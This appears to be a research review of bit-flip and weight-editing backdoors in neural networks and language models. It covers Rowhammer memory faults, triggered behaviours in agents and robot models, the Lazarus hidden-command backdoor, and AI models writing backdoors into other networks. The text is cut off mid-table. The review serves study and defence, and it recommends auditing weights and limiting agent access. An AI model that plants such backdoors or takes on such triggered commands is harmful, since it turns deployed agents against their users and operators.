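Most language models store their weights as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give the power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, which many current models use, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, so it covers a far wider range with less precision.

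The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5 in FP16. Flipping the last mantissa bit makes it 0.500488, flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit makes it 32,768. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the format can hold. The same flip would turn 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later calculations and can stop the program.

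To save memory, many models use 8-bit integers instead. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, use a standard version of this format, in which a weight w with bits b₇ to b₀ is

w = s(−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

All the weights in a table share one scale s, which makes the largest weight equal to 127 steps. If the largest weight is 0.5, one step is about 0.004, and a weight stored as 10 is about 0.04. Flipping b₇ turns 10 into −118, or about −0.46. This makes the weight almost 12 times as large and reverses its sign, but it is still within the table's normal range. No flip can change an 8-bit weight by much more than the size of the largest weight in its table.

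Flipping a few bits leaves almost every weight unchanged but may change one enormously, whereas Garg and colleagues spread a tiny change over all the weights. Studies of bit flips count the flips because each one is hard to make in a real computer.

The number format probably also explains why studies disagree about random flips. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which worked with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, states that corrupting random bits does not disrupt language models. But when *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) flipped 68 random bits in a robot-control model with BF16 weights, the model failed every task. Each 16-bit weight has one top exponent bit, and flipping it makes an ordinary weight enormous. The chance that 68 random flips hit at least one such bit is about 99%.

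### From damaged classifiers to a one-flip backdoor

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the bit-flip attack on neural networks in 2019. They cut an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits out of the 93 million in its weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This attack damaged the classifier's performance generally, but a year later they used bit flips to install a backdoor, which they called a targeted bit trojan.

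The number of flips needed for a backdoor then fell quickly. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the 2020 method took 84 flips in a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and a 2021 method called ProFlip took 12. At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues presented a backdoor that needs only one flip.

A few flips can be enough partly because the attacker designs the trigger to suit them, as Hong and colleagues did for some of their handmade backdoors. A trigger chosen in advance is harder to use, because the flips may also have to make the network recognise it.

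Implanting a behaviour can be much harder in text classifiers. *TrojText* (Lou, Liu and Feng, 2023) used a particular sentence structure as the trigger, so a sentence about anything could be rephrased to carry it. The targets were BERT and two other transformers of similar size, XLNet and DeBERTa. The table also shows how often the original models gave the attacker's label to sentences with the trigger.

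| Model and task | Flips | Attacker's label, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 1,046 | 28.5% → 97.6% | 93.0% → 90.4% |
| XLNet, news topics | 1,471 | 23.7% → 89.8% | 93.8% → 87.1% |
| DeBERTa, news topics | 1,123 | 25.4% → 91.9% | 92.8% → 86.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 611 | 53.9% → 92.6% | 92.3% → 89.8% |
| BERT, offensive language | 740 | 78.7% → 92.7% | 80.7% → 80.9% |

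In the last row, the unaltered model already gave the attacker's label 78.7% of the time, and the flips raised this attack success rate by only 14 points, to 92.7%. The results for news topics are much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

Using fewer flips lowered both the backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs. With 210 flips instead of 1,046, the attack on a BERT news classifier succeeded 83.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 80.7%.

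### One flip can break a language model

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan tested whether a single weight matters less in language models, which are hundreds of times larger than these classifiers. They used seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and kept the altered weight within the normal range of its layer, which rules out the extremely large values described above.

One flip still ruined all seven models when their weights were in BF16. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 77% to zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. The flips also damaged performance on tasks that weren't used to choose them. For example, flips chosen using MMLU reduced two models' accuracy on film reviews from about 90% to zero.

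In each BF16 model, Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 bits where flipping any one of them could push MMLU accuracy below the level of guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, many of these bits were in one part of an early layer, but when they excluded that part, they found 18 more elsewhere.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers gave a little protection. When Guo and colleagues flipped only bits of those integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven flips. But models stored this way usually keep a few values in floating point. When the researchers could flip bits in those values too, one flip was enough in all 14 tests.

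The choice of bit matters far more than the number of flips. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a small language model still had 94% accuracy on film reviews after 500 sign bits were flipped. Their own figures are the worst results from three runs, measured on 100 examples, so they show what a well-chosen flip can do rather than the typical effect.

Wang, Larson and colleagues tested 64 bits chosen by each of five published methods, flipping them one at a time in weights stored as 8-bit integers. The table shows how many of the 320 bits reduced each model's MMLU accuracy by a given share of its original value.

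| Model | Under 10% lost | 10% to 50% lost | 50% or more lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 315 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 197 | 3 | 120 |

Most of these flips did little harm, even though the methods had selected the bits for their expected effect. Nearly all the bits that seriously damaged Mistral came from two of the five methods. The figures for Llama 2 understate the damage, because its original accuracy was only 47.1%, so even a drop to the 25% expected from guessing is a loss of just under half. All 64 of one method's bits fall into the middle or last column for Llama 2, and 61 of them also made the model extremely bad at predicting ordinary text.

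Some flips made a model favour one answer without much loss of accuracy. Flipping any one of 18 bits on one method's list for Llama 2 made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. At least 14 of these flips reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

Almalky and colleagues describe a targeted attack meant to make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to every prompt, which is again a fixed preference and not a backdoor. The method doesn't require the exact weights of the attacked model. The researchers chose the bits on a public model of the same design and found that flipping the same bits also worked on versions fine-tuned for other tasks. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that instead make a model keep generating text until it reaches its length limit.

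Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report much finer control from a single flip, with different bits specifically causing factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful replies. But average accuracy was only 5.2% after the flips said to cause harmful replies, compared with 57.3% after random flips. With accuracy that low, the model seems to be broken rather than controlled, even if some of its output is hostile.

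### False answers to chosen questions

A few more flips can make a model give a specific false answer. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) looked for flips that would make a model give chosen wrong answers to two questions, who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest, while still answering other questions correctly. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, in both BF16 and 8-bit versions.

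The attack worked on all three models, taking 3 or 4 bit flips in Qwen, 7 in the DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama, depending on the number format. All the flips were in the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token.

The false answers in these tests were plausible. Qwen named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo, a real mountain in Ecuador. Guo and colleagues also tried two unrelated answers, the Japanese name "Sakiko" and an invented "Mount Anon". The table shows Qwen's results and its accuracy on school mathematics problems and trivia questions after the flips.

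| False answers | Flips | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison only | 1 | 84% | 49% |
| Chimborazo only | 3 | 83% | 62% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 81% | 48% |
| Sakiko only | 8 | 68% | 33% |
| Mount Anon only | 14 | 61% | 36% |
| Sakiko and Mount Anon | 32 | 60% | 32% |

Unrelated answers took more flips because the original model gave them much lower probabilities. Guo and colleagues call an answer plausible if its first token is among the model's 20 highest-scoring candidates at the point where the correct answer would begin. They found that, before any flips, a typical token of "William Henry Harrison" had a probability of about 1 in 1,800, while a typical token of "Sakiko" had a probability of about 1 in 5 million. This suggests that the flips partly strengthen a tendency the model already had.

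Even the flips that produced plausible answers seem to have damaged the models considerably. Guo and colleagues don't report the original models' accuracy, but Qwen still answered 62% of the trivia questions correctly after the three flips for Chimborazo. Unless those flips improved the model, the original was at least that accurate, so the single flip for Harrison lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. In their main comparison, the three models' trivia accuracy was 61% to 73% after a different bit-flip attack with 50 flips, and 36% to 52% after the TFL flips. The number formats differed, so the comparison is rough.

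The structure of the last layer may explain this loss. Each token has its own row of weights there, and its score is the overlap between that row and the vector h of numbers coming from the layer below. If a flip changes the row's weight in position j by Δ, the token's score changes by

Δ · hⱼ

This happens in every context, whether or not anyone has asked about presidents. In Llama, the first token of "George" scored about 26.4 and "John" about 17.4, so "John" needed 9 more points to produce the false answer "John Adams". If hⱼ is 20 at that position, a Δ of 0.45 is enough. But "John" then gains 9 points wherever hⱼ is 20, and it may replace the right answer to a question about someone else. Several flips together can be more selective, but none of them depends on the whole question.

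When flips were allowed throughout the model rather than only in the last layer, the two unrelated answers in Qwen took 21 flips instead of 32, and accuracy was much higher, at 78% on mathematics and 49% on trivia. In Llama, plausible answers took only 4 flips instead of 13, but accuracy on mathematics fell to zero.

Preserving the model's other behaviour also took deliberate effort, as it had with Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' classifiers. Guo and colleagues normally rejected flips that did too much harm on unrelated test material. Without this check, the search through all of Qwen's layers for flips that would produce the unrelated answers failed after 50 flips, and the model could no longer do mathematics at all.

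These results show a chosen error on particular inputs, not a trigger that works in any context. Guo and colleagues used the same two questions to find the flips and to judge success, and they did not test other wordings, so the altered Qwen might answer "Who was America's first president?" correctly. The search included four similar questions whose answers it was meant to protect, but the researchers reported no separate test on new ones, so the model might name Harrison in answer to many other questions about presidents.

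### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, tested a trigger on new prompts. They attacked language models acting as shopping agents, which take several steps to search for products and recommend one. The attacker wanted an ordinary word, such as "sneakers", to trigger a recommendation for a certain brand, such as Adidas. All the models used 8-bit weights, and the attack could flip 50 bits.

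In some other tests, the trigger appeared partway through the task, such as in a list of search results. In others, the attacker wanted the agent to use a certain online service but still give the same final answer. The researchers tested six models in each setting.

| Setting | Attack success | Same final answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
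| Trigger partway through the task | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Choice of online service | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

In the first two settings, the last column covers only inputs without the trigger. It measures agreement with the original model rather than accuracy. None of the test prompts were used to find the flips, so the behaviour generalised to new requests. This result is the best evidence so far that a few dozen flips can install a triggered behaviour in a language model.

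Triggers that appeared partway through the task worked much less well, succeeding less than 62% of the time in five of the six models. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the text at that stage, which can be more than seven times that of the user's request. This fits the geometric argument that a trigger is harder to detect when many other features are active at once.

It is less clear how selective these backdoors are. The study doesn't report how often the original agents recommended the attacker's brand, and some may already have suggested Adidas to people looking for sneakers. It also doesn't test similar phrases, such as "running shoes", so the true trigger might be footwear in general.

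The same study shows how much the earlier classifier attacks relied on specially designed triggers. When Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the 2020 bit trojan method on the shopping agents with the same 50 flips but ordinary words as triggers, it succeeded between 0% and 56% of the time. Their own attack didn't depend on one particular set of bits. When they protected the 100 bits that mattered most to it, a new search found others, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

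*FlipVLA* tests selectivity much better, though its models control robot arms instead of writing text. They take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. The trigger was a red mug in view. Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 bits in each of two models and tested them in four sets of simulated tasks.

The flips adapt one of the network's existing units to detect the mug. Most change the weights going into that unit, so that it responds to the mug and barely activates otherwise. The rest change a single weight leading out of it, so that its output disrupts the robot's movements. Tyukin and colleagues' stealth attacks also combine a detecting unit with outgoing weights, but the attacker can set those weights freely.

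Zhao and colleagues directly measured whether a real trigger produces a signal strong enough for one unit to detect, which the geometric theory could not establish. In several early layers, a few of the network's activations were enough to tell whether the object was in view, while deeper layers generally required more. The network was therefore already computing most of what was needed to recognise the trigger, at least for a distinctive object in a camera image.

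The attack success rate was between 90% and 100%. Task success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on ordinary scenes and by at most 6 points on scenes with objects that were not part of the task. The researchers also tested one model on objects that resembled the trigger.

| Object added to the scene | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Red mug (the trigger) | 0–1.9% |
| Orange mug | 64.9–82.9% |
| Purple mug | 80.6–93.5% |
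| Green, blue, yellow or cyan mug | 92.2–99.1% |
| Red object of another shape | 81.3–100% |

The original model completed about 98% of tasks with such objects present, so the orange mug clearly triggered the behaviour some of the time. But the backdoor responds mainly to colour and shape combined. The success rate was still about 94% with a blue mug next to a red box, which have both features but in separate objects.

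Suitable flips existed but were hard to find. A search that did not separate detecting the mug from disrupting the movements had an attack success rate below 1% with the same number of flips. BadVLA, an earlier method that trains a backdoor into such models, reached 7% when the researchers replaced its gradual weight updates with single bit flips.

The attacker controls when the robot fails but not what it does instead. In effect, the flips damage the robot's behaviour generally, but only when the mug is in view. Making the arm carry out a chosen movement would be a harder test, which Zhao and colleagues did not attempt. The attacker comes closer to full control with the shopping agents, choosing both the trigger and the response, but the response is only a preference for one brand or service.

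### From simulated flips to real memory

Most of these experiments changed the weights in software. An attacker without permission to edit the model needs a hardware fault to make the same changes. The best-known one is Rowhammer, which Yoongu Kim and colleagues described in 2014. Computer memory stores bits as electric charges, and accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. A program running on the same machine can therefore sometimes flip bits it isn't permitted to change. These flips affect only the copy of the model in memory, so reloading the model from an intact file removes them.

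Real flips are much less precise than simulated ones. As *ROBBIN* explains, early backdoor studies assumed that an attacker could flip any bit, but only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and bits the attacker didn't choose may flip too. A single unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin both the model and the backdoor. *ROBBIN* therefore designs its backdoors around the known faults of a particular machine. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) first assumes that every selected bit flips, then adds the limits of real memory.

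Greater control also tends to require more flips, which makes it harder to achieve in hardware. One flip can wreck a language model, but making a model give plausible false answers took 3 to 14, and implanting the triggered behaviours took 50 and 68. Neither Wang, Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report any physical flips. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues say that they carried out their flips on a computer with DDR3 memory, an old type. They report that about 5.5 million of the memory's bits could be flipped, but give no results for a model altered in this way.

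A few attacks have worked on real hardware. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists damage to neural networks stored in ordinary computer memory, the one-flip backdoor of 2025, and flips in graphics memory that weakened a language model's safety training. *BridgeHammer* (2026) extends backdoor attacks to computers whose main processor and built-in graphics processor share memory.

Graphics memory matters most for language models, because they usually run on graphics processors. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer works on an NVIDIA graphics card, and used it to reduce image classifiers' accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. In 2026, a follow-up, *GPUBreach*, used flips in graphics memory to gain unauthorized privileges.

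After *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit in a small block and detect some larger errors. On the card in that study, it was off by default and could slow models down by up to 10%. Error correction makes attacks considerably harder but does not rule them out. Guo and colleagues cite a 2019 study that got past it in ordinary computer memory. They also report that DDR5, a newer type of memory, at first seemed much more resistant because tests flipped bits in only one of ten modules, but later work flipped them reliably.

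People who run language models don't all consider the threat realistic. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* describes a related weakness, in which bits flip in stored prompt data instead of weights. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, received a report of the weakness and a proposed fix from the research team. They declined the fix because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

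## Backdoors written into language models by designed weight edits

Someone who can edit a model's stored file can set any weight to any value and isn't limited to the bits that can be flipped, but they have to know which values to write. For language models, the first workable method came from research on correcting facts, which was unrelated to backdoors.

### A layer as a memory

In a transformer, a feed-forward layer usually follows each attention step. It contains two main tables of weights. The first determines how strongly each of several thousand units responds, and the second, W, turns those responses into the layer's output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is a pattern of unit responses, and its value v is the output that the key retrieves, so Wk = v.

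One table can store many pairs if their keys barely overlap. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular keys of length 1, and W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. Then Wk₁ = v₁, because the second pair contributes nothing when W is applied to k₁. Adding or replacing one pair takes a rank-one edit.

To find out where a model retrieves facts, Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle", through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name ("Space Needle" in this example) lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of this effect.

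They then edited one of these layers so that "Space Needle" would retrieve Paris. The key was the layer's average response to the name after various random openings. A gradient search found a value that made the model answer "Paris". The new table is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. Λ is the difference between the wanted value v and the value that W currently retrieves for k, scaled so that W′k = v exactly.

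The earlier two-weight example, in which the shortest change aimed at (3, 4) also affected (4, 3), illustrates the role of C. If nearly all ordinary inputs pointed along (4, 3), this formula would give something very close to the longer change, (0.214, −0.286), which doesn't affect the output for (4, 3). The side effects then fall on inputs that ordinary text rarely produces. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' formula for trained backdoors, δ = −ηH⁻¹g, works in much the same way, because the curvature H is C times a constant for a linear layer with squared-error loss.

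In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original. Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on the largest weight change, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments, reached 92.3%.

### From a fact to a trigger

A rank-one edit could implant a backdoor by pairing a rare word's key with a value that leads to the attacker's answer. A rare word seems to make a good trigger because ordinary text seldom produces the same pattern of responses. However, the trigger's key changes with its context, because attention mixes information from the surrounding words into each token. The edit's effect is proportional to the new key's overlap with C⁻¹k, so if a different sentence reduces that overlap to 60% of what it was, the edit makes only 60% of the intended change, which may not be enough to alter the answer.

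Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, concluded that no single key can represent a trigger in every context, so they used several, taken from 15 examples in which the trigger appeared in different sentences. They also edited the model to give the right answers for the same examples without the trigger. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. The attacker wanted the models to label film reviews "negative" and news stories "sports" when the trigger was present.

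| Task and model | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, no examples in the prompt | Clean accuracy, a few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 XL | 0% → 100% | 57.8% → 57.8% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 0% → 100% | 64.2% → 64.3% | 92.7% → 92.6% |
| News topics, GPT-2 XL | 0.1% → 99.95% | 51.9% → 52.2% | 61.2% → 60.9% |
| News topics, GPT-J | 0% → 100% | 61.5% → 62.5% | 68.9% → 68.9% |

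The last column is the best evidence that the edits did little harm. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL barely beats guessing on film reviews, so it has little accuracy to lose on that task.

The edits also changed longer answers. In a test where the models gave opinions on various topics, the trigger made those opinions negative about 96% to 97% of the time, up from 5% to 7% before the edits.

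Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data achieved similar success on film reviews, but it took 67,349 examples and did more damage. GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated reading test fell from 44.5% to 31.6% after fine-tuning, but only to 44.3% after BadEdit. Even after further training on all the clean film reviews, BadEdit's backdoors still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J.

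It is less clear how selective these backdoors were. Liu and colleagues compared earlier backdoors made by editing weights and found that none had been fully tested for selectivity.

Editing the same model repeatedly can do more harm than a single edit suggests. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which edits weakened a model's general abilities or made it very bad at predicting ordinary text after only a few edits. Others found gradual forgetting followed by a sudden collapse. This makes sense if each edit leaves small errors for other keys and the errors add up. Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 corrections into one model without this problem, but they used very narrow detectors in an added block.

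### Changing what a model writes

*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the same kind of editing to Llama 2 7B, using 5 to 30 examples. The goal was for a triggered model to carry out the user's task and also write about a subject the attacker had chosen, whereas classification requires only one correct token.

With 15 examples, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on film reviews and news topics, 94% on factual questions and 96% on news summaries. Across all the tests, the model produced the unwanted content without the trigger at most 1.4% of the time. The scoring was generous, though, because Qiu and colleagues first searched for keywords, then had GPT-4 and people re-examine only the apparent failures. This second step could raise the success rate but not lower it.

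Success on news topics fell from 99.8% to 66.7% when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the examples made the context more complex, which fits the idea that a trigger's key depends on the words around it. They also report high success with 100 different wordings of a task, but they chose a new trigger and made a new edit for each wording, so this result doesn't show that one backdoor survives rewording.

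Results were worse for a second model, Baichuan2 7B. Its backdoor worked on 99.8% of film reviews, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89.9% to 70.8%. The false trigger rate was only 0.45%, because it counts how often clean inputs produce the attacker's text and does not reflect the loss of accuracy.

Another approach targets a general tendency instead of particular words, using a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations in two kinds of response. In one example, *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns the difference between activations in a model's shortest and longest chains of reasoning into weight edits meant to shorten its reasoning. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), Yin, Han and colleagues wrote a steering vector that weakens a model's safety training into the weights, so that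 it takes effect only when a trigger is present.

### Seven units in an agent

In *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited models that work as agents, meaning that software runs the commands the models write. They call the method Lazarus because it puts dormant units to use. A unit is dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

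Each edited unit promotes one token. The first unit responds to the trigger, the second to the trigger followed by the command's first token, and so on. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven units. In the main tests, the command only printed a short message.

Tyukin and colleagues had found spare units by removing them one at a time, which left open whether a network could lose many at once. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 units together in two of their models. The models' predictions changed by less than 0.001 on average in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. This means the next-token probabilities shifted by at most about 2.2 percentage points on average.

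They also prove that one unit per token can be enough. The proof requires that, at each step of the command, some direction separates the model's internal state from its states on ordinary inputs and at the other steps. If so, the average shift in ordinary next-token probabilities is at most

√(κ/2) + ε

where κ is the KL divergence caused by switching the units off and ε can be as small as the attacker likes. Like other such guarantees, this one covers only the ordinary inputs included in the calculation. Simple classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from ordinary ones on new tasks, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than what the theorem requires.

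They report that the attack works on all three models they tested, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. The table gives results for two of them, with a trigger that appeared partway through the agent's task. Leakage is the share of sessions without the trigger in which the whole command appeared.

| Model | Units edited | Examples used | Attack success | Leakage | Change in ordinary predictions (KL) |
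|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

In Nemotron, 23 examples were enough to install the backdoor, and the other 2,382 mostly helped preserve the model's other behaviour. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found the same imbalance in classifiers. Qwen's ordinary predictions, by contrast, changed little even with only 23 examples, but its backdoor was much less reliable.

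The zero leakage is impressive but doesn't establish perfect selectivity. Nemotron's figure comes from 2,169 sessions, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. These sessions were ordinary agent tasks and standard test questions, so they didn't test inputs that closely resemble the trigger. The context around the intended trigger may also help activate the behaviour. When Zeng and colleagues cut each session off just before the trigger appeared, a simple classifier could still predict better than chance whether the trigger would follow.

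The edits had at most small side effects on Qwen's other abilities. Accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems fell from 61.7% to between 57.5% and 60.4%. On a second set, the original model scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored between 65.4% and 65.8%. The original completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. That difference could easily be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

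The researchers measured most of the success rates on recorded sessions, by supplying the earlier tokens of the command and checking whether the model predicted each next one. A model that passes this test would also write the whole command by itself if it always picked its most likely token, but agents often choose tokens with some randomness. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* also describes a live demonstration. With ten units edited, Nemotron worked normally on a server for three turns, then issued the planted command when a certain error message appeared.

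Sharing an altered copy of a model is not difficult. Zeng and colleagues note that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model performed normally on standard tests. 송 (2026) reported in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* that nobody had observed real misuse of Lazarus.

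Zeng and colleagues recommend that companies and sites distributing models inspect the weights, compare each model with the one it is supposedly based on, and show where it came from before anyone downloads it. They advise users to prefer traceable releases, deny an agent access to passwords and important systems, log what it does, and approve consequential actions themselves. They warn that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. Limiting an agent's access seems especially sensible because it helps even if every inspection misses the edit.

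### From one answer to a sequence of actions

Changing the answer to one question, as with the Space Needle, is the easiest of these tasks. Changing how the model classifies any review that contains a trigger is harder because the trigger has to work in new sentences, but the output is still only one token.

A command requires several tokens in exactly the right order, and one wrong token can make it useless. If errors were independent, Qwen's six-token success rates of 51% and 83.7% would mean that it got each token right about 89% and 97% of the time. Even at 97% per token, a 100-token answer would be exactly right only about 5% of the time.

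Different agent programs also expect commands in different formats. Zeng and colleagues made a single edit to Qwen to cover many formats. It succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with two agent programs whose formats were in the training examples, and 40% of the time with one whose format was not. The edit therefore generalised somewhat, but much less reliably than a change of class.

Lazarus gives precise control over a short, fixed output, while MEGen's output adapts to the user's request but is less predictable. None of these edits made an agent pursue an attacker's goal over many steps and adjust to what it found. An attacker may not need that, because one command can start a separate program that carries out the rest of the attack. The possible harm therefore depends more on the agent's permissions than on the length of the command.

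### How far these edits are perturbations

Lazarus changes a tiny fraction of the model's weights, though the individual changes can be large. Each edited unit has three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 entries, a common length for a model of Nemotron's size, the seven units have about 86,000 weights in total, or 0.001% of the model.

BadEdit's edits of GPT-2 XL covered 31 million weights, about 2% of the model. The number of weights doesn't reflect how simple these edits are in structure. The second weight matrix in a GPT-2 XL feed-forward layer has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, or about 10 million. A rank-one edit can change all of them, but 8,000 numbers (6,400 + 1,600) are enough to describe it.

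These edits also weren't calculated from the weights alone. Meng and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues ran the model on text to obtain keys, then used a gradient search to find the values. Yin and colleagues calculated their edit without gradients but still needed the model's activations on sample prompts.

Lazarus helps test whether such edits differ from training. Its first version calculates the weights directly, without gradient training. This achieved high attack success in most settings but could seriously disrupt ordinary predictions. With the mid-task trigger, Nemotron's KL divergence was 2.82, and a few hundred gradient steps on the same seven units reduced it to 0.0022. In this case, calculation could install the backdoor, but preserving the model's other behaviour took some training.

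The calculation wasn't always necessary either. When Zeng and colleagues started the gradient steps from the units' original weights, the attack still succeeded 78% to 98% of the time on Qwen and Nemotron. That version is hard to distinguish from fine-tuning a very small part of the model, so the objection to Garg and colleagues' work applies here too. Training seven units is, however, much narrower than training a whole network.

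People also made the main design choices. Liu and colleagues point out that in all the earlier editing methods, researchers chose the layer, the background statistics or the rule for changing the weights. Lazarus is a partial exception, because Claude Code, an AI coding agent, found its central idea in February 2026. The researchers spent the following months turning that idea into a general method. Wang and colleagues still class Lazarus as a specialised editing procedure, rather than one in which a general language model selects the weights to change on its own.

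## Weight edits chosen by another language model

In nearly all the methods described so far, people decided how to calculate the change to the weights. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general language model could make this decision. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of another network and a goal in plain language, and Astra worked out which weights to change without gradient training. They call this weight-space programming.

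### Repairing a small language model

Their best-known result is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its answer length limit. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's weights, or 0.016%. The table gives the results Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
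| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

As noted earlier, the edit may only have removed an obstacle. It also isn't a backdoor, because it acts on every input.

Finding this small change took a lot of work. Astra had practice problems and could run the model on them 50 times, with up to hundreds of examples per run. The session lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage.

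Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues that the work mixes two abilities that should be treated separately: understanding raw weights without tools, and improving a network with the help of code. Backdoor studies similarly differ in whether they let the editing model run the network it is changing.

The next day, Felipe Penha published a backdoor experiment in which Google's Gemini edited the same small Qwen model to give a chosen reply to a harmless question about the weather (cited in Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, *TrojanMaxxing*, 2026).

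### Five editors that could not run the target

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can write backdoors into a neural network by inspecting only its weights. Each model received a trained network and a plain description of the backdoor, but no examples from the task. It could not run the network or compute gradients, and it received no feedback on its edit.

Each of the five editors worked on three networks: a small classifier of handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The trigger was a white square in the corner of an image or a particular word at the end of an article. Before the edits, the trigger produced the attacker's label at most 1.3% of the time.

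| Editor | Digits: weights changed | Photographs: attack success | Photographs: clean accuracy | News: attack success | News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
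| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

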